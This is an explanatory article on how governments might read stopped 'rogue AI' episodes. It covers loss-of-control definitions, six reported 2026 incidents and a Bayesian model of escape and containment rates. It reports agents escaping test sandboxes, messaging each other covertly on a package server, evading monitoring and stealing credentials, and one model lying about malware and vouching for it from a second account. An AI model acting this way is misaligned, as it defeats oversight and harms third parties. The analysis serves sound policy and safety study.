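# Does stopping a rogue AI episode reassure governments or alarm them?

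## What are the two readings of a stopped rogue AI episode?

A rogue AI episode is an event in which an AI system takes consequential actions that its operators did not authorise and did not at first control. The best-known example so far occurred in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a security test at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. People stopped the intrusion, and governments then had to decide how to interpret it. The question matters most to those considering a binding agreement on AI, meaning a treaty or other instrument that, unlike a voluntary pledge, creates legal duties between states.

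On the reassuring reading, a stopped episode shows that existing safeguards work. On the alarmed reading, any escape from control shows that they are unreliable, even if somebody stopped it. Both readings are easy to hold because "safeguards" covers measures that prevent, detect or stop an episode, so safeguards can fail to prevent an episode and still stop it.

### Does a stopped episode count as loss of control?

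Officials and journalists often call such an event a "loss of control", but whether it qualifies depends on the definition. The phrase generally means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Some experts add that people must also have no clear way to regain control, and under that stricter definition a stopped episode may not count.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared several definitions of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They argue that loss of control in this sense may already be happening, since one coding system wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal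 has a broader definition, which would include a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) require a failure of human oversight with "potentially catastrophic consequences". Because the catastrophe need only be potential, an episode that people stopped in time could still count.

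Other definitions exclude every stopped episode. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines loss of control as advanced AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". If engineers switched the system off, there was a path. Somebody could fairly object that the path was far from clear to the people involved before the shutdown, but few people judging the event afterwards will put it in the same class as an episode that never ended.

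The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of scientists, used the same wording in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". A stopped episode can therefore count as a loss of control if stopping it was extremely costly, but not otherwise. The report also explicitly distinguishes these scenarios from current cases of AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

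So one official can say that loss of control has never occurred, another can say that it occurs every month, and both can be correct by a respectable definition. Stix and colleagues worry that loose usage invites false alarms and that vague usage makes real early signs hard to spot. They propose degrees of loss of control instead. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain; they put its ceiling at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a 2011 US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, Ritika Verma and Steven Kelly use reversibility as the marker on their five-level severity scale. They explain in an Institute for Security and Technology *Q&A* (2026)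 that people can still correct course at level 3, but that this ability starts to break down at level 4.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain instead that most writers never define control. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It follows that control always belongs to somebody and exists at some level, and that people who lose it at a low level may keep it at a higher one. For example, a laboratory can lose control of an agent while the country around it keeps running normally.

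### Isolation and containment

A second word, "containment", causes even more trouble. Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm*, an analyst firm's commentary on the Hugging Face break-in, lists "failed containment" among the causes, referring to the walls of the test environment. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote of the same event that Hugging Face "detected and contained the intrusion on its own". Both statements are accurate, so a reader can conclude that containment failed or that it succeeded, whichever suits them.

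Isolation is the set of barriers meant to keep an AI system inside its test environment. Engineers usually call it a sandbox. Containment means stopping an episode after it has begun and limiting its harm. If an agent escapes isolation, people may still be able to contain the episode.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses containment in this later sense, to mean the steps that stop an ongoing incident. Neutralisation, which removes the threat, and recovery, which repairs the damage, come afterwards. A contained system may still exist, and if people relax their measures before neutralising it, the incident is no longer contained. Gruetzemacher is writing about catastrophes, but the order also holds for small episodes, so a contained episode is not necessarily over.

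### One episode, two arguments

Suppose a company is testing an AI agent that balances electricity supply on a simulated copy of a regional grid. The engineers believe the copy is not connected to the real grid, but they have overlooked an old maintenance link. The agent finds the link and, over nine hours one night, changes settings at fourteen real substations because the changes raise its score. An engineer at the neighbouring grid operator notices odd voltages and calls the company. The company's staff cut the link, shut the agent down and restore the settings by morning, and nobody loses power.

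Two ministers read the same briefing. The first argues as follows:

1. A rogue AI episode occurred.
2. People stopped it before it did serious harm.
3. So the safeguards work.
4. So the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. So states do not need a binding agreement.

The other argues:

1. A rogue AI episode occurred.
2. It occurred although the company had safeguards in place to prevent it.
3. So the safeguards are unreliable.
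4. So the remaining risk is not acceptable.
5. So states need a binding agreement.

Both ministers accept each other's first two steps, which are facts about the night. They disagree at step 3, partly because they mean different things by "safeguards". The reassured minister means the telephone call and the shutdown, while the alarmed minister means the barrier that was supposed to make the call unnecessary. If each said which safeguard he meant, they could agree that isolation failed, that detection took nine hours and came from an outsider, and that stopping the agent was easy once somebody tried.

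They would still disagree about what to infer. The reassured minister can reply that no engineer relies on one barrier, and that a system with several layers has worked if the last layer holds. He has some expert support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some specialists consider catastrophic outcomes implausible, in part because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour. It also observed, in February 2026, that when models showed control-undermining behaviour in the laboratory, they typically failed in basic ways or got caught.

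The alarmed minister can answer that the last layer held against this particular agent, on a night when an alert engineer was next door. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. OpenAI, the developer in the July 2026 case, describes trying to understand "why existing safeguards failed" in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Casper and Mindermann (2026), two of the lead writers of the Singapore Consensus, count the growing number of malfunctions and cases of misuse as evidence that preventing harm is not enough by itself. They and their co-writers therefore recommend better preparation for failures, which is on neither minister's list.

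Step 4 is about the future. The reassured minister assumes the next episode will look roughly like this one, while the alarmed minister assumes the next agent will be more capable and harder to stop. The briefing on the grid doesn't show which assumption is right, so someone could accept that every layer performed well and still refuse to call the remaining risk acceptable.

Step 5 is a separate inference in both lists. Someone who finds the risk unacceptable might want a national law and no treaty, while someone content with her own country's safeguards might want a treaty because she distrusts other countries'. To support this step, the alarmed minister could borrow a premise from Casper and Mindermann's document, that coalitions usually address AI risks better than individual companies or countries can. She could have used that premise before the agent found the maintenance link.

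### Declining a treaty for other reasons

A third minister reads the briefing. She agrees that the barrier failed and that the next agent may be worse, but she will not sign anything, for reasons unrelated to the grid.

One such reason is rivalry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to build very powerful AI, each comparing the payoff from leading, L, with the payoff from following, F. A disaster reduces both players' payoffs by the same amount, D, whoever causes it, so D cancels out of the comparison. A frightening episode may therefore convince both players that D is larger than they had thought without reducing the pressure to go first. A player who believes its own system is the safer one will even speed up, because a worse disaster makes it more important to get there before the careless rival. In the model, an episode matters only if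 it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for damage. This result depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything.

Restrictions also give up some of the benefits of AI, and a government may care more about those benefits than about the risks. The US executive order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in AI" rescinded earlier directives in the name of American dominance and innovation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the main policy events of 2025. The order predates the episodes of 2026, so it was not a response to them.

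Some people think AI could never become dangerous on a large scale, and they see a stopped episode as a curiosity. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a study which found that sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. If that is even roughly right, an episode in which nobody lost power will not persuade them.

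Disbelief resembles the reassuring reading because both leave a minister calm. But if the engineers had failed to stop the agent, the reassured minister would have had to change his mind, because their success was his evidence. The disbeliever would not have, and neither would the minister who fears a rival.

Official statements about a stopped episode therefore fall into three classes:

- **Stopping cited as proof of safety.** "Our engineers had it off the grid by breakfast. The system worked."
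- **Escape cited as proof of failure.** "The company told us that the agent could not reach the grid, and it did."
- **Decision argued on other grounds.** "We will not tie our companies' hands while others race ahead."

The reason an official gives determines how the response is classified. Policy alone is a poor guide, because a minister who is reassured and a minister who fears a rival would both refuse a treaty, for different reasons. Private belief can't be observed. A long speech may contain more than one kind of reason and so fall into more than one class.

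### Policy windows and warning shots

Which reading officials adopt matters most in the weeks after an episode, because the opportunity to change policy often closes quickly. John Kingdon called such an opportunity a policy window, and political scientists have studied the idea since he published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises his framework. Three streams run through any government, largely independently: problems that compete for attention, policies that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes the national mood. A policy window is an occasional chance to join them. Policy entrepreneurs, who invest time and money in a cause, use it to attach their preferred solution to the problem of the moment. Kingdon meant the framework for problems that people can think about in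 more than one way, such as a stopped episode. The alarmed reading adds a problem to the first stream, and the reassuring reading removes it. AI policy has not always waited for events, however. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* examined 63 strategic AI documents that the US federal government curated between 2016 and 2020 and found minimal attention to focusing events, the sudden happenings that draw attention to a problem. *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, argues that a window opened in 2022, before most of the truly harmful capabilities existed, and so invited attempts to regulate technology that nobody had yet built.

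People who hope an episode will open such a window call it a warning shot, meaning an event that makes an extreme future risk vivid to officials and the public before the worst happens. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot "for us and for the world".

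## How were the rogue AI episodes of 2026 stopped?

Responders shut down some of the rogue agents of 2026. Others carried on until their task ended, and the company running them found out weeks or months later. Six episodes have enough public information to compare. The important facts about each are who noticed and how soon, who stopped it, whether the agents stopped by themselves, what harm they did, and when the public found out.

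### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that entered Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. In July, OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products and relied on isolation instead. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). Those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other. The models rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more often they probed the limits of the test environment.

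The agents first communicated without permission two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note requesting it on an internal OpenAI server, which supplied agents with software packages. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and writing their own. Around 26 May, when some agents also reached the internet, an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden access, but training and testing continued.

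According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts as early as 13 May and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were mapping the network for ways in, though they saw no sign of a breach. "Imagine if they caught this behaviour in May," he said.

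OpenAI had a clearer chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Their advice was understandable, because an agent that attacks computers during a hacking test looks much like one following its instructions.

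A week later the agents' traffic overloaded and crashed the server. On 5 July responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server without the weakness they had found, and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders of the incident response still did not understand that the agents were communicating with each other. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents got back onto the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that server, which was one of the few things they could reach from inside the test.

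Agents in several runs then inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. They ran their first commands on its systems on 11 July, and in under 13 hours they went from access to a single worker (a program that processes users' datasets) to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 workers and taken four private code repositories, some private data, and many passwords and keys.

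What ended the intrusion is less clear than the rest. The Cloud Security Alliance credits Hugging Face with containing it, and Hugging Face had cancelled some stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it. But OpenAI writes that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives, and by 12 July one of them had downloaded a large private file from a related benchmark. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running record of these episodes, summarises Hugging Face's own timeline as ending with the agent cleaning up after itself. So the defenders may have shut out agents that had little left to do. The end date is also in dispute. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He counts 17,600 actions against Hugging Face between 9 and 16 July, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). If he is right, some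 of those actions came after the three days that OpenAI describes.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring never caught the intrusion into Hugging Face. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, it detected odd activity from agents in separate runs that were breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account, and one agent solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began. OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two. Willison (2026), in *Now we have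 a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair. It also matters because OpenAI identified its own agents partly through Hugging Face's records. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

The shutdown took longer than the announcement suggested. On 20 July responders blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled the 311 repositories that carried their messages. OpenAI says it had shut down all work that used the research model's family by 23 July. It stopped all training and use of the research model itself on 25 July, then found another version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July.

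On 26 August, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published an investigation it had carried out with the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. In its own technical report, published the same day, OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the episode was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend) as of security. OpenAI adds that the automatic reviewer it offers to customers, which was not running during the test,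 would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions in the runs the company checked.

Neither METR's investigation nor OpenAI's August account covers everything. thezvi calls the investigation "localized and incomplete" in the newsletter commentary *What Also Happened*, and Wiedermann-Moeller's finding about May went beyond what OpenAI had described.

Hugging Face suffered most of the harm, and its security team spent two weeks on repairs, according to Bonta's complaint. The agents also used a customer's program at the cloud company Modal as a base, and for storage they used a stolen user account at an organisation that OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data, but it had to rebuild parts of its research systems.

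### Security tests with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own logs. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. It published the results on 30 July.

In these cases the models did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet. The security testing firm Irregular ran the tests with internet access on because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that in one case the engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real web domain. The vast majority of runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the models targeted the real domain.

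TheBlaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) gives the most detail on what the models did:

- Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 entered the company with the matching name and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. All four met evidence that the company was real, and all four kept going. In two of them the model reasoned that the company must still be part of the test.
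- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public index from which Python programmers install code. It stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems. The model's reasoning had raised the possibility that it was on the real internet and then dismissed it, partly because the computer's clock showed the year 2026.
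- An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 real systems instead, and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic did not stop any of the runs before they finished, and it learned about the oldest one roughly three months later. The only intervention came from outsiders, whose automated scanners got the malicious package removed.

In May, one of Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three real companies during another Irregular test. Google says the model ended each intrusion once it determined that it was inside a real company. Google knew about the episodes by July but said nothing publicly until 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had approached it. Willison quotes Google's explanation that the model had done no harm and had stopped by itself, so nothing warranted disclosure.

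This is the only one of the six episodes in which an agent reportedly recognised its mistake during an intrusion and withdrew, and the account comes from the company whose model it was. The account may well be true, but Claude carried on after seeing similar evidence, so one model's restraint is weak evidence that another would stop.

Between 25 and 28 July, testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access with the developers' cyber filters off, and counted 19 unauthorised actions across 122 attempts. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A suspicious user publicly warned that the code contained malware. The agent denied it, then vouched for the code from a second account it had created. The Institute says the attempts failed and, to the best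 of its knowledge, caused no real harm. It notified GitHub and the people affected. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic later reviewed the case and found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model that it was dealing with real people.

Irregular's tests also led models from Meta and OpenAI into real systems. The firm's post-mortem, published on 14 August, doesn't give the total number of such intrusions, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, dismissed it as heavy on "marketing spin".

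### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI model in training was looking up public medical information online when it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal, and opened non-public files. According to the official account in Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, the portal holds statistics on Medicare and medicines but no individual's medical information, and the model did not compromise the underlying Medicare systems.

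OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, and the public learned of it later that month. Neither Mint's account nor the official statements it reports mention anyone stopping the agent, which had presumably moved on long before. In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that since the breach the company had added monitoring to allow "immediate intervention" when a model in training uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. This implies that staff could not intervene that quickly in June.

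Other government sites did better. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes crude hacking attempts by AI agents against a US Department of Education site and Library and Archives Canada. Both attempts failed, and the researchers, who work with the AI oversight lab Transluce, found no case in their data where agents reached non-public information. Here too, the websites' own defences stopped the attempts, without any action by the agents' operators.

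### Trajectory Labs' agents at Epoch AI

In October the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents behave when a task is impossible. It told them to fetch the official answers to FrontierMath problems that do not exist, and repeatedly instructed them never to stop or give up. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the built-in protections on, but Epoch AI has not verified this.

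On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private test logs. Epoch AI's staff noticed and set up a decoy and a hotline through which the agents could write to them. Over three hours, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the agents sent 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages, some posing as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs found its agents' role by reading their transcripts and informed Epoch AI the next morning.

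Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI agreed to continue the tests on a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents worked out that they were on a copy and found the real site again. Trajectory Labs blocked the route, and an agent found another one. From 26 October Epoch AI agreed to further experiments with internet access, so the roughly 65,000 requests that followed had its consent, unlike the first wave. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs suspended all the tests on 2 November. The story reached the press in mid-November. Trajectory Labs has admitted to failings in its procedures, including running experiments without the consent of the organisation affected.

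According to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the agents reached no private data. This was the fastest detection of the six, probably in part because Epoch AI studies AI agents and could recognise what they were doing.

### The email scripts

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that, a few weeks earlier, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after its context (the text that a model works from) was reset. The agent never ran the scripts and sent no email. OpenAI suspects that the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in text, but says it is uncertain, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

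This barely counts as a rogue AI episode, because the agent took no consequential action, so nobody had to stop it. But OpenAI cannot say why the agent wrote the scripts, and the public account doesn't explain why the agent didn't use them.

### Which of these were contained?

| Episode | Who noticed, and when | What ended it | Harm | Public told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within five days; OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face's defenders, or the agents had finished; OpenAI shut its agents down from 19 July | Stolen credentials, private code and data | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
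| Anthropic models, from April | Anthropic, in a log review in late July | The runs finished | Intrusions at three organisations; malicious code on 15 systems | 30 July |
| Gemini test, May | Google, by July | The model itself, according to Google | Intrusions at three companies; none harmed, according to Google | 18 September |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI, which told Australia on 10 September | No known intervention | Access to non-public files; no individual records | September |
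| Epoch AI, from 20 October | Epoch AI, the same day | Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November | No private data lost; staff impersonated | Mid-November |
| Email scripts, autumn | OpenAI, date unknown | The agent never ran them | None | 18 November |

People stopped two of the six and limited the harm, so those two count as contained, though both with reservations.

At OpenAI, a planned safeguard eventually worked. Monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and people shut the agents down the same day. But nobody had stopped the run after an earlier alert 22 days before, and the July alert concerned a different attack from the one on Hugging Face. Hugging Face contained the attack on its own systems, perhaps after the agents already had what they were looking for. The harm could have been much worse, because the agents had administrator-level access but left Hugging Face's service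 running.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that OpenAI "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" in July. A United Nations scientific panel on AI uses "loss of control" in its usual sense, which depends on whether people can reliably stop a system. OpenAI's responders stopped the agents when they tried on 19 July, but they had also tried on 5 July, which makes it harder to say they could do so reliably.

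That earlier attempt closely resembles one in the Epoch AI episode. On 5 July OpenAI repaired the barrier and let the tests resume, and within days agents were back on the internet. On 21 October Trajectory Labs moved its agents to a copy of the website, and two days later they were back on the real one. In both cases people tried to contain the agents better but left them running with the same goal, and the agents got out again. Switching the agents off worked, and nothing in either account suggests that they resisted. The people who started the Epoch AI episode therefore contained it at the second attempt.

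Anthropic's three incidents were not contained, because people could not limit harm they did not know about. The removal of the malicious package comes closest to containment. A planned safeguard did work there, but it belonged to other people, and the code had already run on 15 systems. The Medicare episode also went unnoticed until it was over, and the harm stayed small by luck, because of what was on the portal. If the same agent had been in a database of patient records, the event would have been much bigger with the same detection time.

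Whether a safeguard stopped the Gemini episodes depends on whether a model's own judgement counts as one. If Google trained the model to withdraw from real systems, a safeguard worked all three times. If the model just happened to behave that way, the companies were lucky here too. Google's public explanation doesn't settle which is true. There was nothing to contain in the case of the email scripts.

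### The episodes that outsiders found

These six are the episodes that somebody noticed and disclosed, and there are many more. Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and had made only 27 of those cases public. Infobae's headline presents the figure as an admission, but the article attributes it to the complaint, and no court has tested it yet. OpenAI says it notified dozens of third parties whose security its models may have bypassed or whose services they may have disrupted. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first batch of incidents that the company released under a new disclosure framework, on 17 September.

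Outsiders found much of the rest. One group of researchers found that OpenAI's agents had turned a German-language wiki into a message board for cheating on tests, and within a week Reuters published *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026). Three of the wiki researchers also reported a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes code to programmers. After the wiki story, the Wikimedia Foundation checked its own sites and found edits, heavy traffic and some failed attacks. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) dates agent activity to 6 March or earlier, two months before the first message on OpenAI's server, and links at least some of what it found to OpenAI's agents.

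The detection times in the table probably make detection look faster than it was. They leave out episodes that nobody has detected yet, and the episodes that take longest to detect are the most likely to be missing. However, victims tend to notice serious damage, so the missing episodes are probably milder on average than the break-in at Hugging Face. Several of the late discoveries were trivial. On 18 July a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them. Ordinary filters at the receiving end stopped both long before Anthropic disclosed them in October.

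There is some evidence that OpenAI now responds faster. Another agent escaped during training on 20 September, and five days later the company announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. Bonta says the work had resumed by 1 October. thezvi accuses OpenAI of deliberately delaying its disclosures but thinks it now responds much faster. The first outside check should come from METR, one of four organisations that OpenAI has let into its laboratories, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess how well the company monitors its largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of training in which the agents first began leaving each other notes.

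## What does a stopped episode show about the safeguards?

When people stop a rogue AI episode, isolation has failed to keep the agent in, but containment has limited what it did once it was out. The episode is therefore evidence about how well each safeguard works, and it can raise or lower an estimate of the danger.

One quantity is λ (the Greek letter lambda), the number of times a year that agents escape control. The other is q, the chance that people stop an escape before it runs its course. Together they give r, the number of escapes a year that nobody stops:

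r = λ(1 − q)

If agents escape four times a year (λ = 4) and people stop three of every four escapes (q = 3/4), one escape a year goes unstopped (r = 1). A stopped episode raises the estimate of λ, since an escape happened, and also raises the estimate of q, since somebody stopped it. The first change raises the estimate of r and the second lowers it, so the net effect depends on what the observer believed beforehand.

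An unstopped escape is usually far less harmful than a disaster. For example, nobody is known to have stopped the agent that opened non-public files on the Australian Medicare portal, and the harm was small. Calculating the risk of a catastrophe from r requires a third number, the chance that an unstopped escape becomes a catastrophe. The 2026 episodes give no way to estimate that chance.

### Who learns what from a near miss

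Suppose two people at a warehouse learn that forklifts nearly hit somebody ten times last month but never did. The safety officer has years of records, which show about one collision for every 50 near misses. At this pace she expects a collision roughly every five months, so the news is bad for her, and twenty near misses would have been twice as bad. A newly hired driver doesn't know how often near misses end in collisions. Since all ten ended safely, he can reasonably conclude that the horns, the mirrors and people's reactions work better than he had supposed.

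Neither is making a mistake. The safety officer already knows q, so she can learn only about λ from a near miss. The driver is unsure of q, and every near miss that ends harmlessly is evidence that q is high. This is why a manager who reports near misses to make staff careful can end up reassuring them, because they don't have the ratio of near misses to accidents in mind as the manager does.

Nobody in AI has records like the safety officer's. No rogue AI episode has yet ended in catastrophe, so nobody can count how many episodes it takes to produce one. Researchers who treat every escape as a warning instead base their ratio mostly on laboratory experiments and on arguments about what training does to AI systems. People who accept those arguments have good reason to find a stopped episode alarming, while people who reject them have some reason to find it comforting. Hearing about more stopped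 episodes may only comfort the second group further.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for real AI systems. Ruth expects 0.1 escapes a year and Owen expects two. Neither knows how good people are at stopping escapes, so both treat every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. Ruth therefore starts with r = 0.05 and Owen with r = 1.0.

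How far new evidence moves Ruth and Owen depends on how sure they already are. Statisticians often describe a belief about a rate with a Gamma(a, b) distribution, which has an average of a/b and carries roughly as much weight as having counted a escapes in b years. Ruth's belief about λ is Gamma(0.5, 5) and Owen's is Gamma(10, 5), so each carries the weight of about five years of observation. The matching distribution for a chance such as q is a Beta distribution, and Beta(1, 1) represents complete ignorance about q. Ruth and Owen also assume that λ and q are independent, so learning one would not change their belief about the other.

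A year passes in which one agent escapes and people stop it. Both observers update in the same way:

1. For λ, they add 1 to a for the escape and 1 to b for the year. Ruth's average becomes 1.5/6 = 0.25 and Owen's becomes 11/6 = 1.83.
2. For q, they add 1 to the first number in the Beta distribution for the successful stop. This gives Beta(2, 1), whose average is 2/3, so 1 − q averages 1/3.
3. For r, they multiply. Ruth gets 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.083 and Owen gets 1.83 × 1/3 = 0.61.

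Ruth's estimate of the danger has risen by two thirds, while Owen's has fallen by almost two fifths, though their opinions of q improved by the same amount. Ruth had thought escapes were rare, and her estimate of λ rose to two and a half times its earlier value, which outweighed her better opinion of q. Owen had already expected escapes, so the only real news for him was that someone had stopped one.

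After the event, Owen still thinks the danger is about seven times as great as Ruth does. "Alarmed" and "reassured" describe which way a person's estimate moved, so a reassured person can easily be more worried than an alarmed one. An official who says an episode reassured him may still think the risk is intolerable.

Other years would have moved Ruth and Owen differently:

| What happens in the year | Ruth's r (was 0.05) | Owen's r (was 1.0) |
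| --- | --- | --- |
| No escape | 0.042 | 0.83 |
| One escape, which people stop | 0.083 | 0.61 |
| One escape, which nobody stops | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Six escapes, all of which people stop | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Owen finds a stopped escape more reassuring than a year with no escapes. A year without escapes gives him no information about whether people can stop an agent, and he is sure they will have to. No number of stopped escapes in a single year would bring Ruth's estimate back to 0.05. If people stopped fifty, her estimate would be 0.16 and Owen's 0.19, so enough evidence brings their estimates close together, provided they hear about every escape.

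Among people who hold their beliefs as firmly as Ruth and Owen do, a stopped episode would reassure those who had expected more than 0.25 escapes a year, or one every four years, and alarm those who had expected fewer. Firmness matters too. If Ruth had held the same expectation of 0.1 escapes a year as firmly as if it rested on twenty years of evidence, one stopped episode would have moved her from 0.05 to 0.048, which would have reassured her slightly.

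Leaving out the email scripts that an OpenAI agent wrote and never ran, 2026 had five well-documented episodes, and people contained two of them. If Ruth and Owen treated those five as one year's evidence, Ruth's r would rise from 0.05 to 0.52 and Owen's from 1.0 to 1.43. If they also counted the Gemini intrusions as stopped, because Google says its model withdrew by itself, the figures would be 0.39 and 1.07. In both cases, both observers would end up more worried than they started. These figures are crude, since an "episode" here can include several intrusions, and the unstopped ones did limited harm. But they suggest that someone like Owen can take comfort from 2026 only by ignoring the unstopped episodes.

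### Escapes that never enter the record

Ruth and Owen hear only about escapes that somebody notices, but they assume these are all the escapes, so they overestimate q. Suppose that agents escape ten times a year, and that people notice half of the escapes and stop nine out of ten of those. The public record would then contain five escapes a year, of which an average of 4.5 were stopped, and a reader would put q at 0.9 and r at 0.5. But nobody stops the five escapes that go unnoticed, so the true q is 0.45 and the true r is 5.5, eleven times the reader's estimate.

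Escapes that nobody notices are probably milder on average, so the real danger may not be eleven times greater, but there could still be many of them. AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their agents, according to an Axios report cited in Homeland Security Newswire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026). Most are presumably trivial, but the total is far larger than the number companies have described in public.

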